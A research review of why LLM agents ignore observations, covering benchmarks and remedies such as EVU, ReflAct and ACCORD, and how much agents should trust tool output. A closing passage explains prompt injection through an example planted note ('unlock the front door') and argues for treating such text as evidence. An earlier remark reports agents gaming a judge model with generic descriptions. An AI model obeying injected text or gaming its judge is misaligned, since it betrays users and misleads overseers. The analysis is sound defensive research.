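To find out when the model settles on a move, Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning at 98,310 points across 1,276 decisions and forced it to choose. The move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the final quarter. They define commitment as the earliest point after which the most probable move never changes, and the median commitment came 49% of the way through. In 753 decisions, the text also contained an identifiable final choice. Commitment came before that choice in all but one of them, by a median of 523 tokens.

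The most probable move changed six times on average before the model committed to one, and we can identify the last change only in hindsight. Even when the eventual move already had a probability above 0.9, there was a 9% chance of at least one more change. It would therefore be wrong to infer that the model decides on a move early and spends the rest of its reasoning justifying it.

At many of these points, the researchers also asked the model whether there was a wall in each of the four directions, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers switched between correct and incorrect in only 14 of those cases. When the preference shifted from an optimal move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct in 66 of 161 cases.

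So changes in these beliefs explain few changes of preference, but the model may still use its beliefs. The walls are in the input from the start, and the model uses reasoning to work out a route, which none of the six questions covers. It can recount the steps and change its preferred move without changing its beliefs about the walls. The answers to the questions were also relevant, since adding them to a statistical model improved its predictions of when the agent was about to abandon an optimal move.

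The most direct evidence for the fourth explanation comes from three decisions in which the model walked into a wall but, when asked about the same grid in a separate query, correctly answered that the direction it had chosen was blocked. Three cases can't establish how common this is, and the question may have directed the model to a cell it had overlooked when it moved.

The text of the reasoning had a much stronger effect on the choice. Okcu and colleagues combined the grid from one decision with the start of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. When forced to choose, the model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move from the grid's original decision 0.13 to 0.17. By contrast, pushing the activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than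 a random push did.

The transplant result supports the copying explanation at least as well as this one, because the model's choice followed words in its own reasoning rather than the current observation. But the forced choice gave the model no opportunity to notice the mismatch between the two.

The main limitation for studying observational neglect is the environment. The agent sees the full grid at every step and its input contains no history, so it never has to revise an old belief when new feedback contradicts it. If it walks into a wall, the next input shows the grid but not that the move failed.

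### Diagnosis and response in a supply chain

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) used a longer task to separate misreading the world from failing to act. The agent manages an importer's stock for 26 weeks while six hidden conditions change, including demand, port congestion and the state of a canal. Each week it receives noisy figures, writes down its estimate of these conditions and places an order.

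The agent's orders don't affect the hidden conditions, so Deb and Krishnan could calculate exact beliefs from the figures the agent received. They used these beliefs to drive a reference policy, and compared the agent's cost with that policy's cost and with the cost of a simple rule that ignores every sign of trouble:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{reference}}}.$$

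In one episode, the rule cost \$9,101, the reference policy \$6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 \$8,539, which gives a skill of 0.26. Each model played 50 episodes. The last column of the table covers only the episodes with long disruptions.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill | Correctly diagnosed weeks that ended in a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 43% |
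| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 40% |

The models named nearly the same share of problems, usually in the week the problems began, but two of them did worse than the rule that ignored all the signs. So most of the difference between the models must come from something other than whether they noticed a problem. However, the naming score doesn't penalise false alarms, so an agent that listed all six problems every week would score 100%.

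The shortage rates are weaker evidence of a failure to act. Sonnet 5 ran short in 34% of all the problem weeks it diagnosed and 19% of those it missed, presumably because severe problems are easier to notice and the shortages they cause are harder to prevent. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier. Some agents failed by doing too much. After correctly diagnosing a two-week canal closure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro locked in shipping rates for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 units when 117 were already on the way and weekly demand was about 20.

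Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake in another episode. It had diagnosed congestion at the port and had been out of stock for two weeks, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were in transit. Those units were stuck behind the congestion. Deb and Krishnan treat this as a failure to act on a correct diagnosis, but the agent also seems to have had a false belief about when the units would arrive. Whether a failure counts as one of belief or action can therefore depend on which beliefs the researchers measure. Some of the agents' shortfall against the reference policy may also come from missing information, because the policy used the true probabilities that each problem would start, persist or end, while the agents had only a general description.

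*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) found that, after training, an agent in a simulated wholesale business more consistently kept its commitments to protect customers. It also had fewer quarters with severe losses, although the effect on profit was uncertain.

### Facts and actions in ALFWorld

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, came closer to testing observational neglect. They gave 18 systems recorded situations from ALFWorld and several other environments and asked for the next action. They asked separately for facts about the same situations, such as whether the last action had succeeded and what the agent was holding. Only GPT-6.1 Sol reasons before answering, while the other 17 systems pick an option in a single pass.

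For the six most accurate systems, 73 to 85% of wrong actions occurred in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. Li and colleagues conclude that strong models mostly read correctly and act wrongly. But this share is high partly because strong models answer most factual questions correctly. GPT-6.1 had every fact right in 94% of situations. If reading did not affect acting, about 94% of its wrong actions would have followed correct reading, but only 85% did. It chose wrongly in 10.5% of situations when it had the facts right and in 30% when it had at least one wrong, so reading correctly clearly helped. In ALFWorld, 34% of GPT-6.1's supposed errors after correct reading were also optimal actions that the answer key had left out.

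An agent that answers questions about the state correctly but then acts wrongly has failed to use its answers only if those answers determine the right action. Li and colleagues therefore generated situations in which four facts and an ordered list of rules leave exactly one right action. JEV, a fast commercial system, answered nearly all the factual questions correctly and always chose the right action when it received only the facts. When it had to work from the full history, it chose correctly 79% of the time. Adding its own earlier answers to the input raised this to 97%.

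This is the clearest demonstration that a model can extract the necessary facts and still not use them. The result may not apply to agents that reason before acting. GPT-6.1 made 86 errors on the same situations, and it had all four facts right in only 26 of those errors.

Li and colleagues edited single observations, as Chen and Chen did in LOOKOUT. In customer-service tasks, they changed one field of a record so that company policy required a different action. Four systems answered every question about the edited records correctly, but changed their action in only 22 to 57% of cases. The systems tested in ALFWorld, a household game, used the edited information more often, changing their action after 59 to 96% of the edits that called for it. As in LOOKOUT, however, scripted players produced the histories, not the systems themselves.

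### How both accounts can hold

The belief-inertia account rests on neglect cases in which the agent answered wrongly about the observation it had ignored, whereas in the wall cases the agent answered correctly and still moved wrongly. The results are compatible because they come from different agents in different situations. Wang and colleagues studied small trained models with a history in their input, while gpt-oss-20b received a fresh map at every step and had no earlier belief to keep. Wang and colleagues also selected cases by what the agent wrote, so their sample would have excluded an agent that wrote that there was a knife on the table and then walked away.

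The two studies also measure belief differently, Wang and colleagues through the model's answers and Okcu and colleagues through its activations, so one could record a wrong belief where the other records an unused one. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found both problems in the same models. Their beliefs drifted away from the ideal updates, and yet in the repeated matrix games, acting on the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play about 95% of the time. (The prompt asked for a single letter, with no written reasoning.)

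Telling the agent the true state doesn't show whether it already knew that state, because added text can help even a model that already has the information. JEV improved when Li and colleagues added facts about which it had already answered questions correctly. In the grid world, adding one sentence asserting that another move was correct usually changed which move the model preferred.

A better test would use ordinary ALFWorld games with the history in the input and select cases by the command alone. For example, researchers could collect every step where the agent needs a knife, has empty hands, has just received a list that includes a knife, and leaves without taking it. Those facts determine the right action, so they meet Li and colleagues' condition. At each step, researchers would decode from the activations whether the agent represents a knife as being there, and separately ask the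 agent whether one is there.

| Decoded belief | Answer to the question | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | The observation did not change the belief |
| Wrong | Right | The question prompted the agent to read the list again |
| Right | Wrong | The information is present, but neither the answer nor the action uses it |
| Right | Right | The agent can report the fact but does not act on it |

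Researchers would need the same measurements at steps where the agent did take the knife, because a classifier might detect only that the word "knife" is in the input. If the decoded belief is equally clear whether or not the agent takes the knife, a wrong belief can't explain the difference in its behavior. However, the classifier may be detecting information that the model never uses.

Testing whether the command depends on the decoded belief requires editing the activations, and such edits have had mixed success. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, steering the model's belief about its opponent moved its play in the expected direction in about 70% of trials in the simplest games, where chance would give 50%. If an edit does not change the command, the agent might not be using the belief, or the edit might have missed the part of the activations that the agent does use.

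## Making the agent compare what it expected with what it saw

Developers can try to reduce neglect before they know its cause. One approach has the agent write down whether each observation matched what it expected before it chooses its next command. Another has a separate model make the comparison. Both have raised success rates, but they also change how much history the agent reads, how often it writes and what extra facts it receives. Any of these changes could raise success rates even if the agent reads its observations no more carefully than before.

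### One turn of Estimate-Verify-Update

Wang and colleagues designed Estimate-Verify-Update (EVU) as a remedy for belief inertia. An EVU agent keeps a short written summary of its belief, $B_t$, and rewrites it every turn. In their example, the task is to put a clean knife on the countertop, and the summary so far records no knife on the desk, shelf or side table. The agent has just gone to coffee table 2, where the observation lists a cup, a glass bottle, knife 1 and a plate. It then writes, in order:

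1. An estimate, $E_t$, of the outcome it expected. In the published example, the agent moved to the table "expecting to see if a knife there".
2. A verification, $V_t$, that compares the estimate with the observation. Here, the agent notes that the observation confirms the expectation and that there is a knife.
3. A new belief, $B_t$, which keeps the old entries and adds the knife on the coffee table.
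4. Its next command, which can now be to take the knife.

The new summary replaces the old observations in the next turn's input. In symbols, the written steps before the command are

$$E_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid B_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad V_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid B_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t, E_t),$$

$$B_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid B_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t, E_t, V_t).$$

Wang and colleagues describe the estimate as a prediction the agent makes before it processes the new observation, but $o_t$ is already an input to $E_t$. Their ALFWorld prompt also merges the estimate and the verification into a single field called "Reason", where the agent states what it expected to see, what it saw, and whether this confirms its previous belief. The agent therefore reconstructs its expectation after it has the result, and it can fit the expectation to the result without noticing any conflict. The estimate in the example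 is also too vague to be wrong, since no list of objects could contradict an expectation "to see if" there is a knife.

EVU agents compare without having first made a prediction. An earlier method, *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), has the opposite gap. It used RL to train a 3-billion-parameter model that receives images. At each turn, the model describes the current state, reasons about what to do, predicts the next state and then acts, so its prediction comes before the observation. On the next turn, it describes the state afresh from the new image, but no step requires it to compare that description with its earlier prediction.

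The two would be easy to combine. The agent could write its expectation along with its command, and the harness could show that expectation beside the observation on the next turn. This should matter most after manipulations, when the agent has a firmer expectation than during a search.

### Results in games

The table gives success rates in percent without and with EVU. The numbers in brackets are the extra games won, out of 140 and 134 in ALFWorld and 151 and 161 in ScienceWorld.

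| Agent | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted with ReAct | 55.7 → 56.4 (+1) | 47.6 → 49.8 (+3) | 60.3 → 62.3 (+3) | 57.8 → 60.9 (+5) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SFT | 65.7 → 70.0 (+6) | 50.7 → 56.7 (+8) | 19.9 → 49.0 (+44) | 13.7 → 45.3 (+51) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 77.8 → 79.3 (+2) | 54.4 → 58.2 (+5) | 53.6 → 60.3 (+10) | 51.6 → 62.7 (+18) |
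| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 83.6 → 85.7 (+3) | 70.8 → 79.1 (+11) | 49.7 → 70.9 (+32) | 52.8 → 70.8 (+29) |

With EVU, the prompted agent won about 16 more games out of 836, including VirtualHome, a tiny gain of about two percentage points. The effect is probably real, because results improved on all six test sets, which would happen only about once in 64 times if EVU made no difference.

EVU helped DeepSeek more when the agent otherwise wrote no thoughts. In ALFWorld, it raised that agent's success rate from 50.7% to 55.0% on seen games and from 42.3% to 47.6% on unseen ones, nearly matching ordinary ReAct. In ScienceWorld, the agent with EVU still scored about five points below ReAct. For this model, comparing expectations with observations was no better than ordinary thinking, and much of the gain may come from writing anything before acting.

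The trained agents gained far more, especially in ScienceWorld after SFT. Belief inertia could explain this, since Wang and colleagues found neglect mainly in trained agents, but so could the training itself. The EVU agents learned from runs that contained estimates, verifications and belief summaries as well as thoughts and commands. In the notation of the shortcut explanation, the most that a model can gain in SFT by reading the latest observation $o$ on top of the rest of its input $c$ is then no longer $I(a; o \mid c)$ but at least

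$$I(B, a; o \mid c) = I(B; o \mid c) + I(a; o \mid c, B).$$

The first term is positive whenever the summary contains information found only in the observation, even if the expert's next command is predictable without the observation. If the summary must give the knife's location, the model can't fit its training data without using the list of objects. EVU's success after SFT would therefore be as much evidence for the shortcut explanation as for belief inertia.

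By the same reasoning, SFT with EVU should improve how agents read lists, but not how they respond to a manipulation that silently fails. After "take bowl 1", the summary will record that the agent is holding the bowl, which the model can predict from the command alone. Chen and Chen's edited situations could test this prediction, but nobody appears to have applied them to EVU agents.

### Is it the comparison or the shorter history?

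EVU replaces a growing record of observations with a short summary, which could help even if the agent never compared what it expected with what it saw. Wang and colleagues therefore compared EVU with MEM1, which also summarizes the history but has no estimate or verification. In ScienceWorld, EVU succeeded in 70.9% of seen games and 70.8% of unseen games, compared with 67.1% and 64.9% for MEM1.

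They conclude that managing the context is not enough. But EVU's figures here are those of the GRPO agent in the table, which scored 49.7% and 52.8% without a summary. If MEM1 started from the same model and training, it achieved 82% of EVU's gain on seen games and 67% on unseen ones without explicitly comparing what it expected with what it saw. EVU's remaining advantage is about 15 games across both test sets.

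A summary should help most in ScienceWorld, because the environment's replies describe whole rooms. Wang and colleagues also capped the prompt at 5,120 tokens, so a full record of a long experiment might not fit. Yet cutting the history to two turns had barely reduced neglect. This suggests that much of EVU's gain in ScienceWorld comes from solving a problem other than neglect. The inference isn't conclusive, because an agent that writes a summary has to restate what it read, which could reduce neglect in a way that deleting old turns does not.

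Wang and colleagues also found that EVU's advantage grew with the number of subgoals in an ALFWorld task. They attribute this to the greater need for accurate beliefs in long tasks. But long tasks also produce long histories, so the advantage would also grow if it came from compressing the history.

Other comparisons varied what the agent writes before its thought. Take an agent that has to put an apple in the fridge and is standing in front of the closed fridge with the apple in its hand:

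| Variant | What the agent writes first |
|---|---|
| Direct belief | The fridge is closed, and it is holding the apple |
| Restated observation | What it sees, followed by the state of the fridge |
| ReflAct | It has the apple, but the goal is to put it in the fridge, which is closed |
| VAGEN, simplified | The fridge is closed; if it opens the fridge, it will see the contents |

EVU scored highest in every test, both for prompted agents and for agents trained with SFT or GRPO. This counts against the idea that EVU works only by repeating the observation near the end of the input. However, Wang and colleagues published these results only as a chart. The chart's axis for the prompted agent, apparently in ScienceWorld, runs from 58% to 64%, so the variants differ by at most about nine games in 151. The VAGEN variant also uses only VAGEN's format, without the reward for accurate descriptions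 that was part of VAGEN's best version.

More reasoning alone doesn't explain the result. When Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek reflect several times before acting in ALFWorld, it used 153.3 reasoning tokens and succeeded in 46.3% of games, slightly fewer than with plain ReAct. With EVU, it used 138.0 tokens and succeeded in 49.8%, about five more games than with repeated reflection. In VirtualHome, adding EVU to LLM-MCTS, a planner that searches through possible sequences of actions, won three more of the 125 seen games and four more of the 125 unseen ones.

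Wang and colleagues also report that EVU uses fewer tokens overall. Each turn needs more output but less input, and tasks took 18.2 turns on average instead of 20.4. For Qwen2.5-3B, total tokens per task fell from 1,213 to 893. These totals can't cover everything the model processes, because 1,213 tokens over 20 turns is about 60 per turn, fewer than the prompt's instructions alone contain. A saving is plausible for long tasks, but its size is uncertain.

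### Does EVU correct the belief?

Wang and colleagues repeated the yes-no probe on their neglect cases at each stage of an EVU turn. The agent's belief started out wrong, moved towards the truth after the estimate, became correct after the verification and grew much stronger after the update. EVU produced the most confident correct beliefs of all the variants.

The final rise is almost guaranteed because the updated summary contains the answer to the probe's question, as did the description of the true state in the earlier test. The agents had also already failed in these same situations, so nearly any change to the agent or its input would have improved the average.

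The rise after the estimate is more interesting because the estimate may already draw on the observation. In that case, the agent had begun to read the list before it made any comparison. But an optimistic guess that there will be a knife would have the same effect whenever it was right. Having the agent generate the estimate before the observation arrives would distinguish these two explanations.

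### ReflAct: writing down the situation instead of the plan

*ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) is a simpler method that changes only what the agent writes before each command. The ReAct instruction in its experiments tells the agent to think about its current condition and plan its future actions. *ReflAct* replaces this with an instruction to "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal". After finding a spray bottle, a ReAct agent writes that it has found the bottle and needs to take it. A ReflAct agent writes that it is at cabinet 2, has found spray bottle 2, and is closer to placing it on the toilet as the task requires.

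The table shows success rates in percent, with the extra games won in brackets, out of 134 in ALFWorld and 211 in ScienceWorld.

| Model | ALFWorld: ReAct → ReflAct | ScienceWorld: ReAct → ReflAct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 → 93.3 (+11) | 55.9 → 57.8 (+4) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.0 → 66.4 (+18) | 37.0 → 37.0 (0) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 81.3 → 83.6 (+3) | 53.1 → 58.8 (+12) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 → 60.5 (+42) | 27.5 → 33.2 (+12) |

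In one transcript, the agent uses feedback from a failed command to correct its mistake. The agent is at a countertop holding a lettuce. It tries to cool the lettuce with the fridge and gets "Nothing happens." It then writes that the command failed because it has to be at the fridge, walks there and succeeds. Across the four models, ReflAct also reduced the share of commands that produced an error, though its output was slightly longer. Neither result shows how often an agent takes account of a particular observation, since an agent that writes down its location every turn will issue fewer invalid commands anyway.

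Kim and colleagues offer a reason why the wording matters so much. They measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's next action, which is low when the model strongly favours one command. It averaged 1.23 without a written thought and 0.30 with one, so the thought largely determines the command. An agent that repeats its old plan to find a knife will probably act on that plan, but one that describes its current situation can include the newest observation in the text that the command depends on. ReflAct's success would therefore support the copying explanation, with the agent copying from more useful words. It is equally compatible with belief inertia, because writing down the situation may update the belief.

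But describing the situation was not enough. Llama-3.1-8B won 29.9% of ALFWorld games when it stated its situation and goal, about the same as with ReAct, and 39.6% when it also reasoned about its next action. Only the instruction to relate the situation to the goal raised this to 60.5%. *VAGEN* reports a similar result. Agents that only described the current state averaged 0.56 over five kinds of task, compared with 0.67 for agents that reasoned freely and 0.76 for agents that described the current state and predicted the next one. Rewarding accurate descriptions and predictions, and changing how training assigns credit to each turn, raised this to 0.82. Some agents then learned to write generic descriptions that satisfied the model judging them, so an agent's written beliefs can stop depending on what it saw.

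Part of ReflAct's gain may come from agents writing down their reasoning more often. Each prompt contains one worked example, and Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini turn the thoughts in the ReAct example into reflections for ReflAct. In ALFWorld, the ReAct example has six commands but thoughts before only three of them, while the ReflAct version has a reflection before all six. An agent that imitates its example will therefore write more often with ReflAct. In ScienceWorld, where both examples have reasoning before every command, Llama-3.1-8B gained 5.7 points, compared with 31.4 in ALFWorld. The agents that only stated their situation and goal did much worse than ReflAct, so if their examples also had a statement before every command, frequency can't be the whole explanation.

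Wang and colleagues' chart ranks EVU above ReflAct in ScienceWorld, where ReflAct's gains are small. We can't infer from this which would do better in ALFWorld, where ReflAct's own results are strongest.

### Giving the agent a reliable record to consult

A program can also process the observations for the agent. Kumar and colleagues let ReAct and ReflAct agents query a hand-written program about where an object might be. The program performed an exact belief update after every observation. They also tested a memory-only version, which could report where the agent had seen an object but not where an unseen one might be.

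The memory-only version contains only information from the observations, so any benefit from it suggests that the agents were failing to use that information. It helped Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B in some settings, but the full belief consistently helped more, partly because it added information that no observation had supplied. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran out of steps looking for an egg in places where ALFWorld never puts eggs. With the full belief, it received a list of possible places, worked through them and found the egg in the garbage can.

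Sonnet 4.6 solved most of ALFWorld and ScienceWorld without help, and access to the belief made it only slightly more efficient there. An agent also had to decide to ask, and an agent that has just ignored a knife on the table may not think to ask where the knives are.

### A second agent that checks before anything changes

Jiang and colleagues built ACCORD so that the main agent doesn't have to notice its own mistakes. In AppWorld, the main agent works normally until it proposes an action that would change something, such as sending money or placing an order. A second model, the grounding agent, then receives the proposed action, the task and the full record of the run. It searches the record for relevant facts and can make read-only calls to get missing ones, then approves or rejects the action. After a rejection, the harness removes the proposal and adds the evidence to the main agent's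 input, and the main agent tries again.

For example, a user asks an agent to order the items on a checklist, but the shopping cart already contains three other things. An agent that places the order immediately buys those too. With ACCORD, a read-only call retrieves the cart's contents before the purchase, so the main agent can filter out the extra items.

The table gives the percentage of AppWorld tasks completed.

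| Model | Normal: ReAct → ACCORD | Challenge: ReAct → ACCORD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 63.7 → 78.0 | 42.0 → 62.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1 → 92.3 | 73.4 → 84.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4 → 81.5 | 63.1 → 69.8 |

For GPT-5-mini, the grounding agent produced less than half of these large gains. ACCORD also instructs the main agent to look through all the available functions first, inspect real data instead of guessing its format, and re-examine its assumptions when a reply is not what it expected. With these added prompt instructions alone, GPT-5-mini completed 72.0% of normal tasks and 60.4% of challenge tasks. The grounding agent added another 6.0 points on normal tasks and 2.2 on challenge tasks.

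The AppWorld results are also weak evidence about neglect, because the ACCORD agent gathered more information as well as using it. By its second state-changing action on a normal task, it had made 13.2 read calls on average, compared with 8.0 for ReAct. In the shopping example, the agent had never looked in the cart, so there was no observation to neglect. ACCORD's success there mainly supports the view that agents act on too little information. ACCORD also requires extra reads and extra model calls for every change.

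ALFWorld provides a better test. Before each action, the second agent reports the main agent's location, what it is carrying, the objects it has seen, whether each object in the task has appeared, and which receptacles it hasn't visited. The second agent may not give advice or draw conclusions, and it has no power to approve or reject. The main agent then chooses its action again with the report in its input. For the knife on the table, the report would list the knife as seen and give its location.

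GPT-5-mini's wins rose from 77 to 85 of 109 games, Qwen3.5-27B's from 88 to 96, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B's from 36 to 44. A benefit from restating known facts fits belief inertia, since the report may change a belief that the observation did not. It also fits the knowing-doing gap, since JEV likewise chose better when Li and colleagues added its own correct answers to its input, and it fits copying, since the report gives the agent newer text to follow than its old plan.

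ACCORD gives the main agent a second chance to choose, but this probably isn't why it helps. Self-Refine also gives the agent a second chance, by having it criticise and revise its own proposed action, and this reduced GPT-5-mini's wins from 77 to 68. Jiang and colleagues found that the agent often made false assumptions about the environment and rejected good actions because of them.

The second agent's report could also have helped in ways other than correcting neglect. The second agent can look around, examine objects and check what the main agent is carrying, so it may add facts that were missing from the record. Its list of unvisited receptacles makes searching easier even for an agent that has read every observation correctly. Testing a report limited to the latest observation, with no new checks and no list of places to search, would show how much of the eight-game gain comes from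 correcting neglect.

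## How much weight an observation deserves

All the remedies described so far are meant to make an agent give more weight to its observations. That suits ALFWorld, where every reply is true. Elsewhere, sensors give wrong readings, search engines return wrong answers, and strangers write some of the text an agent receives. Ignoring an observation is therefore an error only if it was reliable enough to change what the agent should do.

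### One message at two levels of reliability

Suppose an agent puts a bowl in a cabinet, is 95% sure that this worked, and then reads "Nothing happens." Write $F$ for failure, $S$ for success and $m$ for the message. The odds form of Bayes' rule, which also applied to Anthropic's incidents, gives

$$\frac{P(F \mid m)}{P(S \mid m)} = \frac{P(m \mid F)}{P(m \mid S)} \cdot \frac{P(F)}{P(S)}.$$

The last fraction is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. If the message always follows a failure, so that $P(m \mid F) = 1$, the answer depends on how often it also follows a success.

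| Message follows a success | Odds of failure | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 100 × 1/19 ≈ 5.3 | 84% |
| 30% of the time | 3.3 × 1/19 ≈ 0.18 | 15% |

An agent that carries on as if the bowl were in the cabinet neglects the message in the first case but decides soundly in the second. Failure and success are equally likely when the false-alarm rate is about 5%.

Whether to check also depends on how many steps each choice is likely to use. If a check takes one step and an unnoticed failure wastes six, carrying on without checking wastes about 5 steps on average in the first case and 0.9 in the second, so checking is worthwhile only in the first. If an unnoticed failure wasted 20 steps, the agent should check in both.

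Repeated reports of a failure can be convincing even when each one is unreliable, provided they are independent. With a 30% false-alarm rate, a second independent report raises the probability of failure to 37%, and a third raises it to 66%. If all the reports come from the same broken sensor, the repeats add no evidence.

In standard ALFWorld, "Nothing happens." never follows a successful manipulation, so an agent that sees it should conclude that its action failed, however confident it was of success. The belief update that Kumar and colleagues use similarly assumes that a search never misses an object that is there, so after an empty search, the probability that the object is in the cabinet drops to zero. If searches missed the object half the time, that probability would drop only from 1/5 to 1/9.

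An agent can also give an error message the right weight and still carry on, because it was too confident beforehand. If training in a world where commands always work has made it 99.9% sure a command will succeed, an error message with a 1% false-alarm rate raises the probability of failure to only 9%. The mistake is in its prior confidence, as the shortcut explanation would suggest.

### Reacting by the right amount

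In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested whether models adjust correctly to evidence about an imperfect partner. Each of their 324 scenarios specifies the partner's behavior and the cost and feedback of each action, so they could calculate the best choice at each of three stages. GPT-5.6 Sol chose optimally at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, and the other six models did so in 56.5 to 81.5%.

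Many of the errors were overreactions. In 36 pairs of situations with different evidence or rules, Claude Sonnet 5 always changed its choice when it should have and kept it otherwise, but both choices were optimal in only 86% of pairs. In one pair, the best policy was to keep a basic contract after the partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after it failed. Sonnet chose the performance contract after the success and a guaranteed contract after the failure. Because its choice changed with the evidence, it would have passed a test of whether its behaviour responds to evidence. Sonnet also paid to test a partner in 29 of 32 scenarios where the test cost more than it was worth.

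Agents can also trust tool output too much. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the output of three tools, including a web search and a program that runs code. On average, 14 models repeated a plausible false search result 68% of the time, and 56% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without the tool. For the code tool, the figures were 36% and 34%.

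Not all of this is irrational. Suppose that a model's own arithmetic is right 90% of the time and a code tool's output is right 99.9% of the time. When they disagree and one of them is right, the probability that it is the model is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

The model should usually accept the tool's answer, even though this is sometimes a mistake. Accepting a result that can't be right is a clearer error. In 13% of cases, models accepted an unrelated search answer, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor.

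Stated reliability also had little effect on the models. Six of them repeated false search results 74.9% of the time when the source was labeled as highly reliable and 70.3% when it was labeled as low in reliability, although the prompt told them to consider the label. One would expect a larger difference, even though a low rating doesn't make a search result worse than a model's memory of recent events.

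Telling these six models to compare search results with their own knowledge reduced their use of false results from 75.4% to 67.6%, but also lowered their accuracy with true results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling them to check conflicting results with further tool calls reduced their use of false results less, to 70.0%, but did not lower their accuracy. Methods that make an agent compare its observations with its expectations therefore carry a risk, since the agent may trust the wrong one when they conflict.

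### When worse observations helped

Zenkri and Brock (2026) found in *Probing an Embodied LLM* that an agent could do better with less accurate observations. They had a robot arm open a lockbox with four movable parts that block one another in a hidden pattern. OpenAI's o1 chose which part to move, up to 20 times per attempt. It made ten attempts with colour photographs, ten with photographs and depth information, and ten with an exact text description of each part's position.

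The model o1 succeeded eight times out of ten in every condition, but it reached that rate within 11 moves with photographs and 15 with the exact description. It misread the results of 22% of moves from photographs and 5% from text, so Zenkri and Brock suspected that the misreadings were helping. The third condition fits this explanation less well, because with depth information o1 misread more results (27%) but was slower than with plain photographs. With ten attempts per condition, the differences in speed could also be due to chance.

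They then tested the idea in a simulated lockbox, using GPT-4o and text descriptions. After each move, the simulation reported the opposite of the true outcome with a fixed probability between 0% and 60%. GPT-4o made 30 attempts at each of seven noise levels. It succeeded in 23% of attempts when all reports were accurate. When 40% of reports were false, it succeeded about 2.85 times as often, in roughly 20 of 30 attempts. Its success rate fell again at higher noise levels.

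At that noise level, a report that a part has moved multiplies the odds that it did by only 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. At 50%, the report would carry no information. GPT-4o did best when the reports were very weak evidence, so it can't have improved by learning more from them.

Zenkri and Brock suggest that noise helps by interrupting repetition. When a part is stuck, an accurate report leaves the description unchanged, and the model tends to try the same moves again. A false report changes the description and may prompt a different move. With accurate reports, about 80% of attempts included a repeated sequence of three or more moves. Such loops were least common at 40% noise and correlated negatively with success ($r = -0.69$). However, a failed attempt uses all 20 moves, so it has more room for a loop than a successful one that ends early. Some of the correlation would therefore exist even if noise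 helped for another reason.

The experiment shows that a higher success rate need not mean better use of observations, but it doesn't show that agents should discount accurate feedback. A hand-written strategy based on human behaviour received the exact positions and opened the physical lockbox every time. A useful control would give GPT-4o accurate reports but occasionally replace its move with a random one. If this worked as well as corrupting the observations, the benefit would come from variety, and there would be no reason to corrupt them. Both models date from 2024, and the experiments used a single lockbox layout. GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, nearly always solved RoboQuest's similar bolt puzzle.

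Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, report a similar pattern in newer models. Their agent searches a grid for three keys and an exit, and sees only the 5-by-5 area around it. They varied the noise, meaning how often a visible cell showed the wrong symbol, and switched off all other disturbances. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro won most often at moderate noise, while Gemini 3 Flash did worse at higher noise.

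Each of these success rates comes from only five games, so a single win changes it by 20 points. The noise in these games also differs from Zenkri and Brock's. It affected the agent's view of the grid, while a separate log recorded whether moves had succeeded. The prompt warned that observations might be noisy, which gave the models a reason to discount them.

Another of their tests fits the idea that disruption itself can help. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the environment moved it to a fixed landmark every ten steps, which interrupted its plans without giving it false information. These results also come from five games per setting, and moving the model less often sometimes hurt its performance.

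### Using text as evidence without obeying it

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. The text reaches the agent as an observation, so training an agent to follow its observations more closely might make it easier to hijack.

The risk depends on whether "following" an observation means using it as evidence or obeying it. Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026) argue in *TRACER* that a model should use relevant, valid outside text as evidence without treating commands in it as instructions. Suppose an observation lists a knife on the table and a note that reads "unlock the front door". An agent that heeds the observation believes that there is a knife and that someone has written a note. It has no reason to unlock the door unless its task calls for that.

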